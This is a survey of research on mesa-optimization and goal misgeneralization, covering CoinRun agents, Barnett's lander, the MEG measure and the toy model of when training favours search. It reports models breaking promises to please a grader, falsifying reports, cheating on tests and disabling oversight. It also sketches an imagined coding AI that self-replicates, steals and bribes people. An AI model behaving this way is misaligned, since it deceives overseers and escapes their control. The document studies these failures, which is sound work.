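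This usage has continued. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) cites MesaNet, a sequence model that von Oswald and others presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference. In this literature, the term "mesa-optimizer" does not imply that the network has plans or a goal in the world.

### Optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from any configuration in a broad set, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, and continues to do so when disturbed. This definition requires neither search nor a represented objective.

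One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on $(x^2-2)^2$. Starting at 1 with a step of 0.05 times the slope, the estimate goes to 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.39. If someone overwrites the estimate with 2 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 1.2, and it then climbs towards 1.414 as before. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Similarly, a team of builders with a blueprint will rebuild a wall that someone knocks down at night.

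Flint's definition applies to the whole system, including whatever is changing, and doesn't assume that one part does the optimizing. A growing tree qualifies because it can lose branches, soil or even its trunk and still grow towards full size, though no part of it optimizes the rest. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies weakly, since a small barrier would stop it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system robust to barriers. It also makes the system retargetable, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could send the ball to the top instead. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

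This framework covers cases that troubled critics of the 2019 definition. A missile that steers by formula, for example, is part of an optimizing system because it corrects its course after a gust of wind. Shah liked that the framework made "search" and "mesa-objective" less central, and he used it to restate several arguments about AI risk. He could not restate intent alignment in its terms, because the framework has no notion of what a system is trying to do.

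The most serious objection is that some optimization doesn't unfold over time in this way. For example, a program can use the elimination method to solve directly for the lowest point of a cost function. One commenter said this definitely seems like optimization, yet no estimate moves gradually towards a target, and overwriting a number halfway through would spoil the result. The 2019 definition also excludes this program, but Wentworth's would include it if the program accepted a broad enough range of problems.

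Others thought Flint's definition too broad. One critic pointed out that bacteria spreading through a population and a climate in runaway warming both move toward a narrow set of outcomes, but their remedies have little in common with those for a misaligned AI. This critic held that an agent must also be able to learn, so that it can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The definition also sets no threshold for how much smaller the target set must be than the set of starting configurations. If the target set leaves out only one configuration, the system presumably shouldn't qualify.

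A commenter on *Selection vs Control* proposed that every system that searches must be an optimizing system. Another replied that a search with a bad world model may not move anything in the world towards a target, as with the robot whose map lacks a wall. The first commenter answered that the computer's own state does converge on a solution. Both can be right, depending on whether the system is the computer alone or also includes the building. In a comment on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Wentworth called his own notion of optimization narrower than Flint's.

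### Malign generalization and goal misgeneralization

Two other proposals define a kind of failure instead of a kind of system. The broader one is malign generalization. Barnett uses the term in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* for cases where a system, once deployed, does something worse than failing completely. He credited the term to Hjalmar Wijk, and a commenter noted that Wijk had taken it from Paul Christiano and slightly changed its meaning.

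This definition keeps only the 2019 requirement that training produced the system. Mikulik wanted to keep the reference to goals but granted that the 2019 paper's analysis could have benefited from a broader view. One difficulty with the term is that whether behaviour counts as malign depends on the stakes. An agent that goes to a red ball instead of a door has wasted its time, but the same behaviour might count as malign if the red object were an emergency switch in a power station. A crane that swings at random in strong wind might also count, although nobody would say it was pursuing anything.

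Goal misgeneralization is more specific. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, set out to define it without the "structural assumptions" of the 2019 paper. Their starting point is that two settings of a network's parameters can do equally well on the training data and differ on new data. Most such differences are ordinary errors. To pick out the ones that involve a goal, they define two terms:

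- A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training it from scratch. A new prompt or a little further training would be enough.
- Its behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it already does the corresponding task well there, without any tuning.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal instead. The definition doesn't require the model to have "an internal representation of a goal" or any desire to pursue one.

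Suppose training had produced all three maze programs, and that a little more training would make either the planner or the rule go to blue doors. In maze C both reach the red ball, so both show goal misgeneralization. The table of moves stops with an error there, which is only a failure of capability. In maze D the rule keeps walking into the wall, which isn't goal misgeneralization either, because the rule isn't doing anything well. The planner and the rule are classified the same way in maze C because the definition depends only on what they do and what they could quickly learn to do.

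An earlier definition by Langosco and colleagues applied only to reinforcement learning. Under it, goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy acts in a goal-directed way but earns little reward. They counted a policy as goal-directed if treating it as an agent with a goal explained its behaviour better than treating it as a device. Shah and colleagues' definition covers any kind of learning and adds the requirement that the model could have achieved the intended goal.

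Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and the word "quickly" leaves room for argument. A deeper problem is that one can describe almost any behaviour as success at something. For example, the rule in maze D succeeds perfectly at walking into that wall. They therefore look for examples where the model does nearly as well as possible on a "non-trivial" task, which is sensible but leaves the judgement to the observer. Developers also can't use the definition to decide what to look for inside a network before it fails. It is more useful for demonstrating the problem in many kinds of system than for finding an objective and checking it.

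A system can show goal misgeneralization without being malign, as when it goes to a harmless red ball, and it can be malign without goal misgeneralization, as with the crane in the wind.

### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

One response to the trouble with the word "non-trivial" is to measure how strongly a system's behaviour points to a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) do this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Following Dennett, they hold that ascribing a goal to a system is justified to the extent that it helps predict what the system does.

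The method starts with a goal, which it expresses as a utility function $\mathcal{U}$. For each level of success at that goal, it constructs the most random policy that reaches that level, so that it assumes nothing else about the system. It then finds which of these policies best predicts the system's real behaviour $\pi$, and compares this prediction with random guessing:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

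Here $D$ is a decision, $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

Imagine a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. It sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choice is

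$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

Random guessing gives $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. So does any system with respect to something it can't affect. (A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because wanting to miss it would explain its behaviour equally well.)

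In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that agents scored lower on goal-directedness as their actions became more random. When they enlarged the goal area, agents that acted perfectly also scored lower with respect to the true reward, because success had become easier and was weaker evidence of a goal.

MEG makes goal-directedness a matter of degree and requires neither search nor an internal objective. The table, the rule and the planner make the same moves in mazes A and B, so they get the same score. The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers, and it does not reveal goals that nobody thinks to test. Any deterministic policy can get the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations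 tested, and the score can change after a distributional shift. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that understanding the network's algorithm could help with these problems, but in 2024 they thought behavioural methods were more tractable.

### Proposals and usage in 2025 and 2026

Recent measures are meant to separate having a goal from being good at achieving it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means the model used them fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. For example, a model that is bad at measuring blocks can build a tower of the wrong height and still score 1 if it did as well as its measuring allowed.

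Some researchers have partly returned to examining a system's internal structure, as the 2019 paper did. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with misaligned internal goals might behave well because behaving well serves those goals. It therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, simple models trained to read information from a network's activations. Unlike the 2019 paper, it does not require search.

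Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, proposes to detect mesa-optimizers by how close they come to an ideal agentic objective. The ideal balances curiosity, which concerns prediction error, against empowerment, which concerns the agent's control over what happens. This specifies the content of the objective, which the 2019 definition left open. A planner that scored its plans only by redness would be a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense, but its objective contains neither curiosity nor empowerment, so such a detector might well miss it.

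Other recent works keep the original term but define it slightly differently. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction, stays close to the original definition, describing a mesa-optimizer as a model that performs an optimization by itself, for instance by planning. *Institutional AI* (2026) defines mesa-optimization as learned models becoming internal optimizers whose objectives diverge from the training goals. This makes misalignment part of the definition, whereas Hubinger and colleagues treated whether a mesa-optimizer was aligned as a separate question.

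### Six cases under four definitions

The table below applies four of the definitions to the same cases. In Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search*, the lander is an imaginary spacecraft that switches between learned rules. If its landing pad was always red in training, it may have learned to steer towards red.

Some verdicts come from the people who proposed the definitions. Hubinger and colleagues rule out the bottle cap and include learning algorithms such as gradient descent. Wentworth calls gradient descent a search method and takes humans as his model of general-purpose search. Flint rules out the bottle cap because the water is already inside the bottle, so the system doesn't move towards a smaller target set, and a drop that escapes will not return. He includes a computer running gradient descent and a person working to make money. The remaining verdicts are inferences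 from the wording of the definitions, and some are less certain than others.

Flint's definition applies to a device together with its surroundings, so the thermostat qualifies only as part of a heated room. Goal misgeneralization is a category of failures rather than systems, so the last column shows whether such a failure could arise in each of the six systems, not whether the system meets a definition.

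| Case | 2019 definition: an optimizer? | Wentworth: general-purpose search? | Flint: an optimizing system? | Goal misgeneralization: could the failure arise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No, because it learns nothing |
| Thermostat | No, because it compares no options | No, because it handles only one kind of problem | Yes, together with the room and heater | Not in an ordinary one, which learns nothing |
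| Rule-following lander | No | No | Yes, together with its surroundings, wherever its rules reliably bring it down on target | Yes, if it flies to a red object but could quickly learn to land on the pad |
| Tree-search chess program | Yes | Partly: the search method accepts other goals, but the finished program only plays chess | Yes, together with the board and an opponent it reliably beats | Only if it has learned parts, such as its scoring of positions |
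| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a running computer, if it reliably converges | Not in the method itself, but in the models it trains |
| Human | Probably, according to Hubinger, though not a central case; no, according to Barnett | Yes | Yes, together with the surroundings, when pursuing a goal such as building a house | By analogy, if evolution counts as training: people who use contraception could have children |

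## Whether pursuing the wrong goal requires internal search

In January 2020, Barnett described a lunar lander that steers competently to the wrong place without any internal search. If trained networks can fail this way, the 2019 definition leaves out some of the danger that Hubinger and colleagues wrote it to address. How much it leaves out depends on how much harm such a system could do.

### The red-seeking lander

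The example uses an environment from Gym, OpenAI's collection of test problems for reinforcement learning. An agent fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down on a landing pad between two flags. Barnett imagined one change, which is that the pad is always red during training. The agent still earns its reward for landing on the pad, but it can find the pad by colour alone and ignore the flags. Training might then produce three rules, with thruster power in per cent:

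```python
def lander(red_ground):
    if red_ground == "to the left":
        return {"left thruster": 45, "right thruster": 50}
    if red_ground == "to the right":
        return {"left thruster": 50, "right thruster": 45}
    if red_ground == "directly below":
        return {"left thruster": 35, "right thruster": 35}
```

Firing the right thruster harder tips the craft to the left, and firing the left one harder tips it to the right. If the pad is blue and there is a red crater to the left, the first rule moves the craft over the crater and the third lowers it in. The program never compares landing sites or scores anything. Barnett admitted that a safe landing in a crater is hardly a catastrophe. He suggested imagining a lunar vehicle that drives into the crater when it should stop and wait for instructions.

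The lander located the red ground correctly, so more knowledge of the terrain would not correct its behaviour. One could say that it is mistaken about where the pad is, but Barnett thought one could equally well say that it had a different goal from its designers. A commenter suspected that if both descriptions work equally well, people are probably reading both the goal and the mistake into the machine. That may be true of a machine that follows three rules. Still, "it goes to red ground" predicts where the craft will land, and a behavioural definition of a goal requires little more.

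### Whether a switch is an objective

Barnett imagined a larger agent to answer the worry that only very simple agents work this way. Its outer loop recognizes the situation and calls one of a vast number of subroutines, which might prove a theorem or compute the fastest route to Paris. He saw no fundamental limit to how competent the agent could become. Some of the subroutines could search, but he argued that the failure would still come from the outer loop, which might misidentify the situation and call the wrong subroutine.

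A commenter asked whether allowing search in the subroutines undermined the whole argument. The commenter's example was an agent that cries when it is in pain, smiles at an attractive mate, and otherwise searches for the action likely to bring it the most grandchildren. The commenter thought removing the first two rules would make no meaningful difference to whether the agent was an optimizer.

Hubinger also thought the larger agent fit the 2019 framework, as an optimizer whose objective depended on a switch statement (code that chooses between cases). Barnett replied with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could say that she maximizes the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails, but he thought it more natural to say that she follows a rule with two cases. Hubinger saw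 nothing unnatural in an objective made of pieces, and he expected researchers with good interpretability tools to understand one fairly easily, since a switch is not complicated. Barnett answered that an objective full of special cases explains nothing, because one could also describe a calculator as maximizing the probability of whatever outputs its source code produces.

Which of them is right depends on how many cases there are. Suppose a hospital robot takes samples with red labels to the laboratory and everything else to the storeroom, planning the shortest route each time. In its training hospital, urgent samples always had red labels. In a new hospital they have blue labels, so the robot takes them to the storeroom by the shortest route. A researcher who inspected only the route planner would miss the fault, but would find it by counting the label rule as part of the objective, as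 Hubinger proposed. But if the robot had ten thousand overlapping rules for choosing a destination, stating its objective this way would mean copying out most of the program. Neither description makes the original lander a mesa-optimizer, because the lander does no search that an objective could guide.

Hubinger was more concerned about an objective that changes in a feedback loop with the agent's own optimization, as he thought human objectives do. A person might choose a career for the money, come to care about status, and then choose the next job for its status. He thought such an objective could be much harder to disentangle than a fixed switch.

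### The coin, the cheese and the gem

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained real networks that failed in much the same way as the imaginary lander. Their best-known agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

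An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a replication in which the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the standard agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of their training levels had the coin in a random place.

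"Run right" and "go to the end wall" both fit what the agent did. To tell them apart, the researchers compared the actor, which chooses the moves, with the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Their training method produces both and uses the critic's estimates to help train the actor. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

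The critic's score can mislead anyone looking for a mesa-objective, even though the critic is the obvious place to look because it explicitly scores each situation. Someone who treated that score as the agent's objective would wrongly expect the agent to stop at the wall. The actor does not use the critic's score when it chooses a move, and the experiment does not rule out that it follows a rule such as "keep going right and jump over whatever is in the way".

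The same team trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The team also trained the agent that collected too many keys in Chests and Keys.

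Langosco and colleagues also tested their definition on paths through a grid. The definition depends on whether an agent with a goal or a simple device better explains behaviour. They constructed a path that led to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it came from an agent. A random path got 0.0674. However, the devices in this comparison could detect only what kind of square lay directly ahead. A slightly better reflex, such as "go up until level with the old location, then go across", would also take a shortest path where no walls were in the way, and would probably count as an agent. The researchers wrote that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization.

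### Shields, trees and a bad guide

Shah and colleagues found similar failures in a wider range of systems. In one grid world, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not make this mistake. A fixed preference for shields, without any planning, would be enough to explain the first agent's behavior.

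In another grid world, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that any improvement in chopping increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it drove them extinct. The agent's own success created the unfamiliar situation, without a separate test.

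The researchers also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $j + o - 6$. Each example had two unknowns, so evaluating it required asking the user for their values. When Gopher then had to evaluate $6 + 2$, it output the question "What's 6?" This behaviour is consistent with a goal of asking at least one question before answering, but also with simply continuing the pattern in the prompt.

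Most of these cases were constructed deliberately, but one turned up in an agent that other researchers had built. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed it anyway and scored far worse than a random policy, although it could observe the penalties it was getting. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary capability failure. A less certain example is InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so training may have rewarded answers like this.

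A short rule could produce most of the behaviour in these experiments, and Shah and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without explicit search. But the experiments did not test for search inside the networks, so they do not rule it out. Programs like the lander give the clearest proof that search is unnecessary, because anyone can read their rules. The experiments show that training can produce the same kind of failure in real networks, though they provide little evidence of how common it is, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

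Researchers can also reduce such failures without knowing the mechanism. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in one training level out of 1,000, and an agent that ignores it there loses 1 point. Its average score falls by only 0.001, so training that maximizes the average score may never correct the fault. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead considers training on regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible score in a level. The regret in the unusual level is 1, so when a method minimizes the largest expected regret, the fault affects training even though the level is rare. In grid worlds, such methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

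### Consistent preferences

An agent's choices can suggest search when they are consistent across many new situations. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search would give a system enough structure for people to expect a coherent objective. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured how coherent maze agents' preferences were. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Most trained on one object and then another. After training, each agent faced 276 different pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair.

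If an agent's preferences are coherent, a single score $s$ for each object should predict how it chooses between any two:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If objects A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73%, and A over C 88%. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, although training had not required consistent choices across these pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas the agent that preferred the yellow gem had followed colour.

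So agents can have fairly coherent preferences even though no one has shown that they search. A network with a fixed attraction to each object would produce the same regularity if it moved towards whichever object attracted it more. Coherence supports attributing a goal to an agent, but it is weak evidence about how the agent chooses its moves.

### Attributing goals to language models

Goals are harder to attribute to language models, partly because they have learned from so much human writing about goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, he found that Nim's trainers had been cueing his signs without realizing it. Summerfield and colleagues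 think many claims about scheming similarly depend on anecdotes and experiments without proper controls. In one experiment they discuss, researchers instructed a model to achieve its goal at all costs, and it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to do so. The model's goal came from the prompt, so the result is little evidence about any objective it acquired in training.

Goals are hard to identify partly because people usually infer them from behaviour and beliefs together. Someone who walks to a locked office may want to work there and believe it is open, or may want to check that it is locked. With animals, researchers can assume drives such as feeding and fleeing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, so many explanations can fit the same behaviour.

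One way round this is to change a model's beliefs and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did so to test for reward-seeking, meaning that a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards. A model that seeks reward is normally hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers want, because the grader rewards what they want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps the two. The documents describe only what each party prefers, so they give the copies no examples of a model's behaviour to imitate.

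The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken: grader rewards task completion | Promises broken: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
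|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also widened in a test where the model could falsify a report. On harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later versions followed the grader's preference more on average, while conflicts between other authorities changed their behaviour much less. The researchers also ran the style test on another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, and on a version of it that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. All the evidence about how reward-seeking grew in o3 comes from a single training run, and mostly from short coding tasks.

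This experiment provides more evidence about mechanism than the CoinRun results do. A model with a fixed habit of breaking promises would break them equally often in both conditions, so the late version's choice must depend on something it has learned about the grader. That dependence could come from a simple rule or from search. With a simple rule, the model would recall what the grader rewards and do that, much as the lander finds the red ground and flies there. With search, it would compare the expected grades of several courses of action and choose the highest. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish these possibilities. Their definition also leaves open whether the model seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

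The model's written reasoning sometimes looks like search. In one transcript, the late version considers admitting that it cannot complete the task honestly. It predicts that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down, so it decides to make the promise and break it. The text contains two options, a prediction and a criterion for choosing. But the researchers picked this transcript as an illustration. Across their tests for reward-seeking, the early and late versions mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so they took at least some of those actions without any written reasoning about the grader.

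Finding a goal inside a model would not show that the model uses internal search either. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found that a coding model encodes its next sub-goal before it starts writing the code for it, but this does not show that the model compared that sub-goal with others.

### Wrong goals and severe harm

Barnett's lander shows that a system can pursue the wrong goal without search. Hubinger accepted that simple examples like it were possible, but he doubted that a system could pose a serious risk without optimization. He thought it would need optimization to become capable enough, though he was quite unsure about this. The commenter who gave the grandchildren example offered some support from evolution, arguing that if bundles of heuristics worked just as well in complex environments, it is hard to see why humans evolved to search over actions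 at all. Shah leaned toward thinking that powerful agents could be following heuristics, but he noted that people with different intuitions had not found Barnett's post convincing.

*Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* gives a more specific reason to side with Hubinger. Gillen used to think that language models were useful without being goal-directed, so people could benefit from them without risking misaligned goals. He later decided that this would not hold for useful superhuman abilities. To succeed despite new obstacles, a system needs some model of why its actions lead to particular outcomes, and it has to choose its actions because of those outcomes. For example, if a tall mast stands between the lander and the crater, the lander will follow its three rules straight into the mast.

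Even if Gillen is right, his argument does not show that search in the 2019 sense is necessary. The missile that steers by formula also sets its heading because of where that heading will lead, but it never compares alternatives. Something similar might work for harder tasks, although nobody has shown how much harder they could be.

A system can also do severe harm without overcoming new obstacles. The tree-chopping agent destroyed its forest because it was good at one thing and nothing stopped it. A program that controlled a city's water treatment could hurt many people by following one bad rule in unfamiliar conditions. The severity of the harm would depend mostly on what the program controlled and how quickly people noticed and intervened.

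Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary cases. In one, an AI scheduler learned before the COVID-19 pandemic that Alice likes to meet her friends in restaurants. When she asks for a video call during the pandemic, the scheduler presses her to go out and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Learned habits of persuasion might be enough to produce this behavior, which could endanger many people if the scheduler were widely used.

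In the other case, an AI that writes code wants people to click "merge", the button that accepts its code. It waits until it can act unnoticed, then breaks into other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars, and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues think this exact scenario is very unlikely, but they know of no technical reason to rule out such a catastrophe. It is much harder to imagine fixed rules producing this behaviour. The theft is useful only because it pays for the bribes, and training is unlikely to have rewarded that sequence of actions. The system would have to work out what each step made possible and anticipate how people might try to stop it.

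## Whether training favours models that search

An AI that steals money to bribe people would almost certainly have to plan. Hardly any developer would build such a planner on purpose, so the risk depends largely on whether ordinary training tends to produce models that search. Hubinger and colleagues argued that it sometimes will, both because models have to handle varied situations and because training tends to favour simple models. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so both arguments are theoretical.

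### Diversity and optimization power

The first argument measures optimization power in bits, each of which halves the remaining options. If 32 of a delivery robot's 1,024 possible policies get every parcel there on time, five bits can be enough to leave only those 32. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that guaranteeing a given level of performance in an environment always takes some minimum number of bits.

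Those bits can come from training, which selects a finely tuned model, or from the model itself, which selects its actions as it runs. Training has to find heuristics that work in every situation the model might meet, whereas a model that searches has to find a good action only for the situation it is in, and can do so even if that situation is new. In 2019 developers used far more computation to train most models than to run them, which according to the paper generally favoured tuned heuristics. Chess and Go were exceptions, because the best programs relied heavily on searching before each move.

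A toy model in the paper makes this trade-off explicit. An environment has $N$ instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The trained model applies $x$ bits of its own search in each instance, and $f(x)$ is what training must spend to produce a model that can search this well. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning the policy directly, but training has to spread them over all $N$ instances. The model assumes that training picks the $x$ that gives each instance the most bits in total:

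$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \qquad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \le P$$

Hubinger and colleagues leave $f$ unspecified. Suppose it is $x^2$, so that each further bit of search uses more of $P$ than the last, and suppose $P$ is 10,000. An extra bit of search adds 1 to the total and takes about $2x/N$ away from tuning. The best $x$ is therefore $N/2$, up to a maximum of 100, where search uses all of $P$.

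| Instances ($N$) | Best $x$ | Tuning per instance | Total bits per instance | Total if the model never searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 10 instances, search supplies only about half a per cent of the total, so a developer would lose little by leaving it out. From 200 instances on, it supplies the whole total. Hubinger and colleagues see the same pattern in evolution. Natural selection's tuning was spread across a very varied world, so plants evolved simple policies, while animals with nervous systems can work out some of what to do from their immediate surroundings.

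The result depends on several assumptions:

- The instances share nothing. If 200 mazes fell into 10 groups, and one tuned policy solved every maze in a group, the effective $N$ would be 10 and the best $x$ would fall from 100 to 5. The paper concedes that $N$ is somewhat vague, because instances can be alike at one level and different at another.
- The cost of producing a model that searches doesn't depend on $N$. The paper's reason is that search is a general algorithm that looks much the same wherever it runs.
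- Bits from tuning and bits from search simply add up. In a chess program they interact, because learned heuristics tell the search where to look.
- The model has enough computation to do the search. If it could manage only 20 bits, the best $x$ would stay at 20 for every $N$ above 40.
- Training finds the best split between the two. Gradient descent improves a model by small steps and may never reach that split.

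The shape of $f$ also matters. Suppose that any search takes 5,000 bits to set up, so that $f(x)$ is $5{,}000 + x^2$ whenever $x$ is above zero. With 100 instances, the best model that searches now gets 75 bits per instance, and a model that never searches gets 100. Searching gives more bits per instance only when $N$ exceeds about 141. So the toy model gives a reason to think that more variety favours search, other things being equal, but it doesn't show how much variety is enough. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". They use it to suggest that developers might avoid mesa-optimizers by building many narrow AI services instead of one general system.

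### Compression

The second argument would apply even if there were only one instance. In a maze with 10,000 junctions and a choice of left or right at each, a list of the correct turns takes 10,000 bits. A general path-finding program might take 3,000 bits, and it would solve every other maze too. If training favours short programs, it could produce a model that searches even if the model was trained on only one maze. For a maze with 100 junctions, the list would take only 100 bits, so training would favour the list.

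This kind of compression requires a task with some structure. Chess has a vast number of positions, but a short strategy of tree search guided by heuristics plays well in all of them. A classifier learning random labels for random images has no structure to compress.

The argument also depends on training favouring short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues give three possible reasons why it would. A network of limited size has to fit many skills into its parameters. Developers often add penalties or constraints that simplify the network. Even without a penalty, networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data. Evolution also favoured short descriptions because DNA specifies the brain only indirectly, so the brain's design has to pass through this "information funnel". Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so the analogy with evolution is weak on this point.

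### Reachability and running time

Training might not find a model that searches, even if such a model would score very well. Gradient descent needs a path through the space of possible models along which performance keeps improving, or nearly does. A planner has to propose options, predict their results, score them and choose. Without its `end_point` function, the rest of the maze planner would be useless. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a search algorithm may bring no benefit until a large part of it is in place. Whether training finds one would then depend largely on how well it can escape from parameter settings where every small change makes performance worse.

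That worry is probably weaker for simple forms of search. A network already benefits from comparing two moves by their immediate results, and training could then make it look further ahead, one step at a time. Larger networks, and those that can store intermediate results, also make more algorithms available to training.

Running time is the other obstacle. In the long maze, the list of turns needs one lookup per junction, while the path-finding program may have to explore most of the maze before it moves. A penalty on running time therefore favours doing the work during training and storing the results. Hubinger and colleagues speculatively conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. They also suggested that developers could reduce the benefit of learned search by building a strong search algorithm into the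 system.

The compression argument therefore depends on how training weighs short programs against fast ones. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (Ivan Vendrov, 2022) argues that training hardly rewards shortness.

### Vendrov's objection

The usual measure of a program's complexity is the length of the shortest program that performs a given task, however long it takes to run. Vendrov gives the extreme example of bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. Bogosort is probably about as short as a sorting program can be, but it takes 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten cards. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Vendrov suspects that this preference makes search look like a more natural solution than it is.

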